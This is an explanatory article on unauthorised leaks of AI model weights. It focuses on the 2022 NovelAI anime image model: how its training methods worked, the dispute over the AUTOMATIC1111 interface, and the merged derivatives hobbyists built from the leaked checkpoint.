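# Leaks of Below-Frontier AI Model Weights: NovelAI, Miqu and Similar Cases

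## What a weight leak is and how to judge its effect

A weight leak is the publication of an AI model's weights without the developer's permission. Weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's code, are enough to run and modify the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model, which lets them decide who may use it and for what. After a leak, anyone who finds the file can decide that for their own copy. Several models that were not the strongest of their day have leaked. The two best documented are an anime image generator from the company NovelAI, which leaked in October 2022 after a breach, and "miqu", a language model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024.

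### What a copy of the weights allows

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs the model on a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch, based on the model's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

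All that spending produces a file, and often not a very large one. In the tests in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), a language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 15 GiB at the usual 16 bits per weight, which is small enough for a memory stick. Running the file is also cheap compared with producing it, so a leak gives away the expensive part. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates the computing cost of the final training run for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, at $12 million. Running BLOOM, a freely downloadable model of similar size, for a day costs about $240 and yields some 150 million words.

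A leak also takes away the developer's control over how the model is used. On a paid service, every request passes through the developer's computers, where the developer can filter, log or refuse it, or close the account. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identify five changes that occur once weights are widely available. More people have access, they can customise the model much further, and they can run it on their own machines without sending data to anyone. The developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor use. Kapoor and colleagues were writing mainly about deliberate releases, but all five changes occur whether or not the developer consents. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that there is no "undo" function. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which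 stops many casual users, but copies on private disks and other sites remain.

Safeguards are weaker too. A model refuses harmful requests largely because of its training, so this behavior is stored in the weights and more training can remove it. Even ordinary, harmless training data can accidentally erode a model's safeguards, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

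Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on new data, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Some paid services offer it, within limits that the developer sets. People who have a copy of the weights are limited only by their hardware, though that limit can be severe. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) estimates that fully fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model takes about 128 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has.

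Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way around this. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, with *d* rows and *d* columns, the adapted table is

*W′ = W + BA*

where *B* has *d* rows and only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, the original table holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together hold 131,072, or 128 times fewer. Hobbyists can afford to train files of that size and can easily pass them around.

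A merge is a new model that someone makes by combining the weights or layers of existing models, usually without any training. In the simplest case it is a weighted average. Another common recipe starts from a shared ancestor *B* (here a whole model) and adds up what each fine-tuned version changed:

*W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B) + …*

where each *λ* sets how strongly one version counts. As Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, explain, all the mainstream methods are linear or nearly so; there are also merges that stack layers from several models into a deeper one. No ordinary paid service permits any of this, because the arithmetic needs the numbers themselves. Merging matters for the size of a leak's effect: among language models, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), merges often become more popular than their parents.

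Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model fits on cheaper hardware at some loss of precision. In Bin Adil and Aamir's example, a 7-billion-weight Mistral model shrinks from roughly 15 GB to 4.4 GB at about 4 bits per weight. Dequantization converts such a file back to a standard number format but does not restore the lost precision. This matters for miqu, which leaked only in quantized form.

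An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download, under any licence. It is not necessarily open source, because developers often withhold the training code and data. A leaked model can also be downloaded, but it is not open-weight, because its developer has not published the weights and nobody has a licence to use them.

### Four kinds of event

Weights can reach new hands in several ways, and the word "leak" tends to blur them.

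| Event | What the developer intended | Who has the weights afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned open release | To publish | Anyone | DeepSeek's R1 language model, 2025 |
| Leak before a planned release | To publish later | Anyone, ahead of schedule | The image model SDXL 0.9, 2023; Meta's Llama 3.1, 2024 |
| Leak of a model meant to stay closed | To keep the weights private | Anyone | NovelAI, 2022; miqu, 2024 |
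| Theft without publication | To keep the weights private | The thief, and anyone the thief supplies | Fireworks AI and Mistral, 2026 |

A leak before a planned release mainly changes when the public gets the model. A theft without publication gives the public nothing, although it may greatly help one competitor or criminal group. It becomes a leak when the thief posts the file, so theft and leak can be two stages of one case, as they were at NovelAI. This may explain why counts differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. That count leaves out NovelAI, and cases in 2026 have since made it out of date.

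Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence on 24 February 2023, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Someone posted the files on the forum 4chan on 3 March, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Other weight leaks are usually compared with this one for two reasons. It was the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model, according to a Vice report cited in Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023). Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley also judged, in a US Senate (2023) letter to Meta, that it significantly raised the sophistication of the AI available to the public.

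LLaMA does not fit the table neatly, since Meta had given the weights to outsiders before the leak. It is closest to the third row, because Meta gave them only to approved applicants.

### Below the frontier, at the date of the leak

A below-frontier model is clearly weaker overall than the best models available when it leaks. If OpenAI's GPT-4 had leaked when it launched in March 2023, it would have been a frontier model, but the same file leaked in 2026 would be weaker than models that anyone can download legally. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score, on which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 gets about 126. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, gets about 152.

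A single overall score averages over many uses, and the gap between models varies from one use to another. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average in early 2026, but its *Open-weight models* gives a figure, published in October, of six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The gap can differ even more from the average for narrower uses. An image model that a small company has trained on one style of drawing may be worse than the leading generators at almost everything else but better than any of them at that style. Each case therefore needs two rankings, one overall and one for the use that made people want the leaked model.

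### Measuring the difference a leak makes

The effect of a leak is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. Kapoor and colleagues apply the same comparison to the harms of open release and call it "marginal risk". A leaked model with thousands of users may have changed little if those users could have had something just as good a week later. Nobody can observe the world without the leak, so the test relies on indirect measures: lead time, the number of later models that descend from the leaked one, and whether the leak revealed methods as well as weights.

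Lead time is the time from the leak to the first open-weight model of equal ability for the same use:

*lead time = date of the first equal open-weight model − date of the leak*

A fine-tune or merge of the leaked model does not end the lead time, because it would not exist without the leak. The developer's own official release does end it, so a leak before a planned release can have a lead time of only a few days or weeks. If an equal open-weight model already existed, the lead time is zero.

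Rethink Priorities made an early measurement of this kind in its study of GPT-3, counting from the model's publication. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months but did not release its weights. An equally good model with downloadable weights, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. The 23-month figure is the relevant one for leaks, because paid access to an equally good model does not let people do everything they could do with a copy of the weights.

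Such gaps can also be used to estimate how long a leaked model will stay ahead of open-weight models. Suppose that open-weight models trail closed ones by *g* months in some use, and that closed models first reached the leaked model's level *a* months before the leak. The leaked model should then lead by roughly *g − a* months, or zero if *a* is larger than *g*. With Epoch AI's four-month average gap, a leaked model that matches the closed frontier of three months earlier should stay ahead for about a month. By this estimate, most below-frontier leaks should matter little. The exceptions should be in niches where open developers are far behind or are not trying.

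A leaked model's derivatives show whether people built on it or merely tried it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) sensibly defines a derivative as a model that takes over another model's weights and changes them by training, quantization or merging. Sharing an architecture or code is not enough. Counts of derivatives can mislead, though, because they include quantizations, which repackage a model without adding anything to it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One IBM language model had 146 derivatives, and 13 of its 18 direct children were quantizations.

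Counts of a leaked model's derivatives also come out too low, because Hugging Face does not require uploaders to name a parent model or verify what they enter. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60% of models on the site have no documented parentage, and people who upload derivatives of a leaked model presumably have an extra reason to leave the field blank. Comparing weights directly can identify some of the missing parents, but only where the files survive. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool picked the right parent in 13 of 13 documented cases. Even many derivatives would not prove that a leak had a large effect, since the same hobbyists might have built on another model instead.

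The question about methods arises because a better model makes leaked weights obsolete, while a leaked training technique may stay useful to other developers in later models. Rethink Priorities describes a "diffusion cascade", in which the spread of datasets, software tools and details of method helps others build comparable models. This makes lead time harder to interpret, because if leaked code helps an open developer catch up, the measured lead time gets shorter even though the leak has had a larger effect.

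In a hypothetical case, a company launches a paid service that draws floor plans. Its model is the best available for floor plans but mediocre at other pictures. On 1 March 2024 someone posts the weights and the training code. On 1 September a university group publishes an open-weight model, trained from scratch, that draws floor plans equally well, so the lead time is six months. By then users have uploaded 50 derivatives of the leaked model, but 35 are quantizations and only 15 are new work. The university group had copied a data-cleaning step from the leaked code and would otherwise have finished on 1 November. The leak therefore brought public access forward by eight months, two more than the lead time.

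Even a correct lead time leaves out some factors, such as the licence. Leaks mostly widen access for people willing to ignore the terms. An architecture firm that respects copyright gains nothing from the leaked file in March, and nothing in September either if the university forbids commercial use. Something similar happened with LLaMA. Stanford researchers built a fine-tune called Alpaca and, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, although the original was already circulating freely.

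Hardware also matters. Two models can be equally capable while one runs on a laptop and the other needs a server. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that a model with 70 billion weights needs over 560 GB of memory for full fine-tuning and 145 GB with LoRA, which still means two data-centre chips. If the university's floor-plan model needs that kind of equipment and the leaked one runs on a gaming computer, many users will keep using the leaked one long after September.

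People can also reasonably disagree about whether two models are equal. *How far behind are open models* uses a method close to the lead-time test, measuring the time between a closed model first passing a given benchmark score and an open model doing so. The gap between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 was about 4.3 months. Across 17 benchmarks, the gap in 2026 was four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten where they were private, possibly because developers of open models train towards the public tests. The choice of test can therefore nearly double the estimate. The uncertainty is probably greater for images and fiction, where equality is partly a matter of taste, and it is often more honest to give a range of dates than a single one.

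## NovelAI, October 2022: what leaked and how the model worked

NovelAI opened an image-generation service on 3 October 2022, and the model behind it leaked within days. Anlatan, the US company that runs NovelAI, had sold an AI story-writing service since June 2021 and wanted pictures to go with the stories. Users typed keywords and received anime-style pictures a few seconds later. A payment of $10 a month bought about 200 pictures of normal quality, and $25 a month bought an unlimited number, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023). The service drew attention at once, especially in Japan. By 13 October people had posted 2,111 works tagged #NovelAI on the illustration site Pixiv, although some may have come from leaked copies.

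On 6 October the company announced on Twitter that someone had broken into its repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and that source code had leaked. Zhang and colleagues give the same date for the attack itself, but the intruder may have got in earlier. The files spread by torrent, a file-sharing method in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another.

### What the files contained

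The announcement mentioned only source code. But in a takedown notice to GitHub dated 30 November, Anlatan (2022) complained that a user was distributing "our model and development code" and had copied the company's backend software, hydra. The filer of such a notice swears to its accuracy under penalty of perjury, so it is good evidence that both weights and code leaked. Zhang and colleagues also describe the leaked material as the model and its training code. Weights for an image model run to gigabytes and are rarely kept in a code repository, so the intruder probably reached other storage too.

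The evidence that NovelAI's add-on modules and story-writing models also leaked is weaker. NovelAI had developed the modules to steer its image model towards a particular style or subject. novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), a page on a Chinese-language community site, reports that a popular free program added support for such modules after the leak so that it would work with the leaked model. This implies that module files were in circulation, but the page draws on an anonymous English summary. Only forum accounts support the claim that the story-writing models leaked, and neither Anlatan's notice nor Zhang and colleagues mention text models.

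Some of the forum evidence is hard to use. In a Hugging Face thread about the later derivative Anything V3, titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, an anonymous poster quoted what looked like a notice from Anlatan to Google about leaked checkpoint files. Other users dismissed the post as spam.

No named source gives the size of the download, but the size of one image checkpoint can be estimated. NovelAI's model is a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from Stability AI. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, described Stable Diffusion that month as a two-gigabyte file, according to the transcript in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not their number, so a NovelAI checkpoint should also take up about 2 GB, or 4 GB if it stores each weight with twice as many bits. A much larger download would have to include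 several checkpoints or other kinds of model. NovelAI had at least two versions of the anime model, Curated and Full, and neither Anlatan's notice nor Zhang and colleagues specify which leaked.

### From Stable Diffusion to an anime model

NovelAI states on its model card that it started from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Mostaque said training Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips at about $4 an hour, or about $600,000, which NovelAI did not have to spend. The leaked model was therefore derived from an open-weight one, and Anlatan lost the roughly three months of work it had added.

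Stable Diffusion has three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers. A denoising network, the U-Net, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using those numbers as a guide. To save computation, the U-Net works on a compressed grid with one cell for every block of 8 by 8 pixels. A decoder then expands the grid into a picture. In training, the software adds noise to captioned pictures and adjusts the U-Net's weights until the network predicts the noise well.

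NovelAI continued this training on anime pictures. The company said on Twitter that it had used Danbooru, an image board whose users label each picture with detailed tags, such as hair colour, clothing and pose. These tags make the collection much more useful for training than ordinary web images, whose captions are often vague or unrelated to the picture. Many of the pictures on Danbooru were reposts from other sites, which angered artists, and Danbooru's operators publicly dissociated themselves from NovelAI.

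The data probably account for much of the improvement, but outsiders cannot tell how much because NovelAI published no test separating the effect of the data from that of its technical changes. Most of those changes helped the model use this kind of data. Tags pack a great deal into a short prompt, which Stable Diffusion's text encoder had difficulty handling. Stable Diffusion was also built around square pictures, while drawings of characters are usually taller than they are wide.

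Anlatan also fine-tuned the decoder for the first version of its model to specialise it in anime textures, especially eyes, according to *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024), a report by its staff on a later model. An eye in a full-length drawing may cover only a few cells of the compressed grid, so the decoder has to supply much of the detail.

NovelAI's model led in anime but was not near the frontier overall. Mostaque expected a better text encoder to bring a future Stable Diffusion up to the level of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, so version 1.4 was presumably behind DALL-E 2. Zhang and colleagues describe NovelAI's model as able to draw only anime.

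### Prompts made of tags

Five days after announcing the breach, the company explained its methods in a blog post, *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*. One change concerned the text encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the lists from the last layer.

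NovelAI took the values from CLIP's penultimate layer instead of its last. CLIP was designed to compare captions with pictures, which requires compressing a whole caption into one short list of numbers. According to the company's post, the values change abruptly in the last layer to prepare for this compression. That may degrade information an image generator needs about which words belong together. The company credited the idea to Google's Imagen model and to discussions among members of EleutherAI, an open research group.

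The swap worked even without retraining, as long as NovelAI applied CLIP's final rescaling step to the penultimate values. The original Stable Diffusion still produced images that matched the prompt, only slightly less accurately. Training with those values then removed the mismatch.

One of the company's test prompts was "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress". Hatsune Miku is a virtual singer with turquoise hair, and early in training the red of the dress tended to spread into her hair and eyes. This stopped at a certain point in training, and it was worse in runs that used the last layer. A harder prompt combined purple eyes, a red blouse, blonde hair and a green scarf on one girl. NovelAI gave no scores or counts for either test, so the size of the gain is unknown. Using the penultimate layer has some outside support, since Ossa and colleagues note that SDXL, Stability AI's larger successor to Stable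 Diffusion, already does so.

Prompt length was a separate problem. CLIP accepts 77 tokens, of which two mark the start and end, leaving 75 for the prompt. A long list of tags easily exceeds that. NovelAI raised the limit to 225 by encoding the prompt in pieces:

1. Take the longest prompt in the batch and round its length up to a multiple of 75.
2. Pad every shorter prompt to that length with end tokens, and cut off anything beyond 225.
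3. Split each prompt into chunks of 75 tokens and run each chunk through CLIP separately.
4. Join the results into one long sequence and give it to the U-Net.

A 100-token prompt thus becomes two chunks with 50 tokens of padding, and a 260-token prompt loses its last 35 tokens. CLIP processes each chunk separately, so it cannot connect a colour at the end of one chunk with a garment at the start of the next. This matters less for tags than for sentences, because most tags make sense on their own.

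The company also had to adjust how the model follows the prompt. At each step Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference:

*ε = ε₀ + s(ε₁ − ε₀)*

Here *ε₀* is the prediction for the empty prompt, *ε₁* is the prediction for the real one, and *s* is a strength setting. NovelAI's post reverses the subtraction, which would push the picture away from the prompt. Both inputs need the same length, so the empty prompt needs padding too.

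The original Stable Diffusion could already make some use of prompts in this longer format. NovelAI trained on prompts of varying length to improve the results, but other developers could add the chunking to existing software without NovelAI's weights.

### Pictures that are not square

Training on a graphics processor is efficient only if it processes many images at once, and all the images in a batch must be the same size. Developers had therefore usually cropped every image to a square from its middle. Models trained this way often draw people without heads or feet. Cropping can also make labels inaccurate. In NovelAI's example, a picture of a king is tagged "crown", but the crop has removed the top of his head, so the model learns to associate the word with a picture that has no crown. Cropping at random positions helped only slightly.

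The company's solution, aspect ratio bucketing, sorts the images into buckets of similar shape, each with a fixed width and height, and fills each batch from a single bucket. NovelAI allowed at most 512 × 768 = 393,216 pixels per image and no side longer than 1,024. The procedure for setting bucket sizes starts at a width of 256 and pairs it with the greatest permitted height, then adds 64 to the width and repeats until the width reaches 1,024. Heights also change in steps of 64, as the code adapted by jamesWalker55 (2023) in *A single function for NovelAI aspect ratio bucketing* shows.

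| Width | Height that would use the whole pixel budget | Height of the bucket | Pixels in the bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,536 | 1,024 (the maximum side) | 262,144 |
| 448 | 877.7 | 832 | 372,736 |
| 512 | 768 | 768 | 393,216 |
| 576 | 682.7 | 640 | 368,640 |
| 704 | 558.5 | 512 | 360,448 |

This pass yields 13 buckets. A second pass with width and height swapped adds five new ones, including 512 × 704, and NovelAI added a 512 × 512 bucket by hand, for a total of 19.

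Each image goes to the bucket whose ratio of width to height is nearest its own. A drawing 1,000 pixels wide and 1,400 high has a ratio of 0.714, so it goes into the 512 × 704 bucket, which has a ratio of 0.727. The next nearest bucket, 512 × 768, has a ratio of 0.667. The software shrinks the drawing to 512 × 717 without distorting it, then trims 13 rows of pixels. A square crop would have removed 400 of the original 1,400 rows, or 29% of the picture.

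NovelAI reports a mean difference of 0.033 between an image's aspect ratio and its bucket's, and says trimming usually removes fewer than 32 pixels. The notes it later published with its code include a sample run with the same mean and a median of 0.023. In the 512 × 704 bucket, a difference of 0.023 means trimming 16 to 23 pixels, which is consistent with the company's figure.

The sample run also indicates that square crops suit this material badly. It sorted about 5.3 million images, and the matching mean suggests that they were NovelAI's training set or something close to it. 69% went into buckets taller than they are wide, including about 41% in the 512 × 704 bucket, and only 8% went into the square bucket. The program skipped 344 images whose shapes were too extreme for any bucket.

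When NovelAI's code chooses a bucket for each batch, it weights each bucket by the number of images left in it. If it chose among the buckets with equal probability, the small ones would run out early and the last part of each pass through the data would contain only the most common shapes. At the start, it would pick 512 × 704 for about 41% of batches and the narrowest bucket, 256 × 1,024, for about 0.3%. Images that do not fill a complete batch go into a shared leftover bucket.

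NovelAI rejected the simpler method of padding each image with blank space to a common size, because the processor would spend time on the blank areas. Bucketing has its own drawback. Images in the largest buckets have 1.5 times as many pixels as a 512 × 512 square, so fewer fit in each batch.

### Hypernetworks

The modules relied on a technique that a NovelAI developer, Kurumuz, began working on in 2021 for the company's text models. A hypernetwork in NovelAI's sense is a small neural network that alters the numbers passing through a larger one while leaving the larger one's weights unchanged. (Machine-learning researchers had already used the word since 2016 for networks that generate another network's weights.)

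In Stable Diffusion the hypernetworks act on cross-attention, the part of the U-Net where the prompt influences the picture. For each position in the picture the U-Net computes a query, *Q*. For each token of the prompt it computes a key, *K*, and a value, *V*. The closer a query is to a token's key, the more of that token's value flows into that part of the picture. NovelAI passes the keys and values through two small networks, *h₁* and *h₂*:

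*output = softmax(Q · h₁(K)ᵀ / √d) · h₂(V)*

The softmax function turns the match scores into shares that add up to one, and *d* is the length of each key. A module trained on pictures by one artist, for instance, can change what "hair" or "sky" contributes to the picture while the rest of the U-Net stays the same. If *h₁* and *h₂* are linear layers, the effect is the same as changing the weights that produce the keys and values, so the method is closely related to LoRA. The two methods differ more when *h₁* and *h₂* are more complicated networks.

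NovelAI had first tried a simpler approach, training only a new artificial "word" for the prompt, but this could not store enough information. The hypernetworks could, but those in the shallow attention layers soon memorised their training pictures instead of learning what the pictures had in common, so the developers penalised those layers during training. According to the post, the final design matched or beat fine-tuning in some cases, especially with few example pictures. The company offered no measurements for this either, but the claim is plausible, since full fine-tuning on a handful of pictures can damage what a model has already learned.

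### How each technique reached outsiders

The training code had leaked, so the intruder's files presumably revealed most of these methods on 6 October to anyone able to read them. Those readers had a five-day head start on most of the methods. Mostaque said that NovelAI had been about to open-source its improvements when the theft happened, and he believed the release was planned for the following week. His remark is second-hand, and it is unclear whether he meant the code or only the methods. If he was right, the leak brought publication of the methods forward by a week or two at most.

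| Item | Leaked files, from 6 October 2022 | Blog post, 11 October 2022 | Later publication by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the anime model | Yes | No | Official release |
| Penultimate CLIP layer | Probably in the training code | Explained | Repeated in 2024 |
| Prompts of 225 tokens | Probably in the training code | Explained | Repeated in 2024 |
| Aspect ratio bucketing | Probably in the training code | Explained step by step | Code under the MIT licence, early November 2022 |
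| Hypernetworks | Modules, according to community accounts | Design explained, no code | None known |
| Decoder tuned for anime | Probably with the weights | Not mentioned | Mentioned in 2024 |

The MIT licence lets anyone use and change the code, including commercially. In its notes, NovelAI says it released the code because the programmer did not want to see "another base model trained with center crops", a reason unrelated to the breach. The package left out the code that loads and trims the images, which the notes describe as easy to write.

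A company that would not touch stolen code could still build its own anime model by following NovelAI's post, which covered bucketing, longer prompts and using the penultimate layer. Mostaque directed people who asked about other picture sizes and longer prompts to that post. But only the leak gave outsiders the weights, and with them the result of training on millions of tagged pictures.

Users could work out how some features operated without leaked code or an explanation from the company. By 9 November, according to novelai.dev, they had found that the service's "Enhance" button enlarges a picture by up to 1.5 times and runs it through the model again with a moderate amount of noise. "Variation" does much the same with more noise and no enlargement.

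### The dispute over the AUTOMATIC1111 interface

Hypernetworks also caused the main dispute after the leak. In August 2022, a pseudonymous programmer, AUTOMATIC1111, had published a free interface that let people run Stable Diffusion on their own computers without typing commands. Soon after the breach, the programmer added support for hypernetworks, so the interface could use NovelAI's modules. By 11 October, users could also train new hypernetworks with it, and a new setting made its images more like those from NovelAI's official service.

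Administrators of Stability AI's Stable Diffusion community on the chat platform Discord asked AUTOMATIC1111 to remove the hypernetwork support. According to novelai.dev, they said a core NovelAI developer was certain that the code had some connection to the leaked source. AUTOMATIC1111 refused, and the administrators imposed a ban.

Mostaque defended the ban in the question session. He said that Stability AI had a strict policy against supporting stolen code, and that leaked code and models could expose the community to legal liability. He had based his decision partly on messages that were not public, and he objected to the programmer's behavior. He added that AUTOMATIC1111 could appeal and that Stability AI had not tried to remove the interface from GitHub.

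AUTOMATIC1111 denied stealing anything. According to novelai.dev, the programmer argued that the new code was original and drew on much older open-source research, and that hypernetworks were not unique to the leaked model. The function in question had been public since 21 December 2021. AUTOMATIC1111 also accused NovelAI of copying from the interface. Mostaque partly agreed, saying that NovelAI had admitted to copying some code under the AGPL, a licence that obliges users to share their changes, and had removed the code and apologised as soon as someone pointed it out.

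If both programs contain a function that was public in 2021, that similarity is not evidence of theft, but it also does not explain how AUTOMATIC1111 knew how to run NovelAI's modules. The ban had already happened when Mostaque described the company's post as just released, so AUTOMATIC1111 had probably added support for the modules before NovelAI explained their design. The necessary details most likely came from the leaked files, directly or through someone who had studied them. AUTOMATIC1111 could still have written original code to read those files. Only a line-by-line comparison with NovelAI's private code could show whether the code was original or copied, and Mostaque did not offer one.

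## What users built from NovelAI's model, and how long it lasted

Once AUTOMATIC1111's interface could run the leaked files, anyone with a suitable graphics card could use NovelAI's model for free, and hobbyists soon began to change it. *SD RESOURCE GOLDMINE 2*, by the pseudonymous questianon, includes a newsfeed that covers the hobbyists' work almost day by day from 31 October to 10 November 2022. questianon often passed on what anonymous posters had written, so the dates are more reliable than the opinions about quality.

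### Anything V3

In entries dated 7 and 8 November, about a month after NovelAI announced the breach, questianon lists two new checkpoints, Anything V2.1 and V3, as a Chinese "finetune/training continuation" of NovelAI's model. Their anonymous maker had released earlier versions, but Kev notes in *The Best Stable Diffusion Anime Models (Comparison)* that these are hard to find outside Chinese forums. V3 spread much further. A user called Linaqruf copied it to Hugging Face and described it in a forum thread, *Welcome to sdupdates Discussions!*, as a "Chinese NAI [NovelAI] Resume Training Model".

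questianon thought V3 drew more detailed characters and backgrounds than the original, although it sometimes overdid the effect and then needed a lower prompt-strength setting. Kev also rated its detail, shading and overall quality above those of NovelAI's model.

In the model card for *ACertainThing*, a rival checkpoint, JosephusCheung called Anything V3 overfitted, meaning that it had learned a narrow range of pictures too well and added details nobody had asked for. JosephusCheung thought this also explained the model's popularity, because it produced attractive pictures even from badly written prompts. JosephusCheung believed that the maker had merged several models, whereas questianon and Linaqruf describe further training. Both could be true, since a developer can train a model and then merge it with others. Anything V3's descent from NovelAI's model is well attested, but without a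 training log or recipe from the maker, the method remains uncertain.

Anonymous files carried a security risk too. The usual checkpoint format at the time could contain hidden code that ran when a user opened the file. The risk was not specific to leaked models, but users of an official release at least knew who had published it. questianon knew of no infections and reported that V3 had passed two scanners for such code, but warned that this did not guarantee the file was safe.

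### How merging works

Merging was cheaper than training and became the more common way to build on the leak. AUTOMATIC1111's interface offered it as a menu option, so users needed no programming skill and no training pictures. The two main methods were the weighted sum,

*W = (1 − a)A + aB*

and "add difference",

*W = A + m(B − C)*

Here *A*, *B* and *C* are whole models, and the software does the same calculation for every weight. The user sets the proportions with *a* and *m*. In add difference, *C* is normally the model that *B* was fine-tuned from, so the method adds only the changes from that fine-tuning to *A*. Both methods work because the models all descend from Stable Diffusion, so a weight in a given position has much the same function in each.

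Berry Mix, one of the recipes questianon recorded, used both. It started with NovelAI's model and added the difference between F111, a model trained to draw female anatomy, and Stable Diffusion 1.4, with *m* = 1. It then took a weighted sum of the result and another hobbyist checkpoint, r34_e4, with *a* = 0.25. The table shows how the recipe changes four invented weights.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
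|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| NovelAI | 0.30 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| F111 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| NovelAI + (F111 − Stable Diffusion) | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| r34_e4 | 0.10 | −0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Final merge | 0.25 | −0.30 | 0.13 | 0.70 |

For the first weight, add difference gives 0.30 + (0.20 − 0.20) = 0.30, and the weighted sum gives 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25. If *S* is Stable Diffusion, *N* NovelAI's model, *F* F111 and *R* r34_e4, the whole recipe comes to

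*W = S + 0.75(N − S) + 0.75(F − S) + 0.25(R − S)*

Berry Mix therefore still contains three-quarters of what NovelAI's training had changed. In a variant called Blueberry Mix, the maker first mixed 25% Stable Diffusion 1.5 into NovelAI's model and later added 15% r34_e4. This leaves NovelAI's model with a weight of 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%.

One recipe, called Fruit Salad, lists seven models and multipliers such as 0.56565656, and ends with a weighted sum of the result and Stable Diffusion 1.5 at *a* = 1. By the formula above, that last step discards the earlier result and returns plain Stable Diffusion 1.5. The recipe may have been a joke, or the older version of the interface it calls for may have handled the slider differently.

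The same arithmetic made models easier to share. On 1 November questianon listed a tool that subtracts Stable Diffusion from a fine-tuned model and saves only the difference, which compresses to about 1 GB. Users could then add the difference back to Stable Diffusion or to another model in the same family.

### OrangeMix and other descendants

The OrangeMix family of merged models was especially popular in Japan. According to Kev, these models usually combine NovelAI's original model with Anything V3 and other anime models, so NovelAI's weights enter them both directly and through Anything V3. Kev describes one of them, AbyssOrangeMix3, as a mix of many anime models that produces unusually realistic lighting.

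Members of a Korean forum built further models from these derivatives. *aichan pick*, a collection of their merges, includes LamentMix, which starts from AbyssOrangeMix3 and blends in several LoRAs at fixed strengths. Another model, Treebark, starts from Anything V3 and adds 0.2 times the difference between two files called "animefull" and "animesfw". The first is NovelAI's leaked anime model. The second is presumably its Curated version, since "sfw" stands for "safe for work". The difference between them is roughly what the unrestricted version had learned beyond the Curated one, including explicit material. The recipe is also a sign that both versions were circulating.

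Hobbyists also trained anime LoRAs on the leaked checkpoint, because an add-on trained on one model tends to work reasonably well on all the models derived from it. Nobody has a reliable count of these LoRAs, because sharing sites sort add-ons by type of base model, and NovelAI's model has the same structure as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Tracing ancestry through merges

None of the four numbers in the final row of the Berry Mix table matches NovelAI's, so a file comparison that looks for identical weights would find no match, even though three-quarters of NovelAI's changes are present. Nobody can work out the recipe from the merged file alone either, because many combinations of parents and proportions could give the same numbers. Some makers also used different proportions in different parts of the network, which makes the recipe even harder to work out. Treebark's recipe sets a separate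 proportion for each of 25 parts when it blends in another model, BasilMix.

Labels often don't show that a model was derived from NovelAI's. Linaqruf labelled *anything-v3.0* on Hugging Face with Stable Diffusion's open licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, despite knowing that the model came from NovelAI's. The page had 704 likes by October 2024. It was still online in July 2026, when Linaqruf's tags listed Stable Diffusion as the model family.

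Some model names are also misleading. The maker of Anything abandoned version 4, and someone else published the models called Anything V4 and V4.5, which Kev calls fake because their style is so different. Researchers have still used them as ordinary test models. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) classifies V4 as animation and V4.5 as art. More recently, users have applied "NAI" to an unrelated model, NoobAI. In the recipe for *NAI-X v2.0*, for example, a folder called "NAI" holds NoobAI files.

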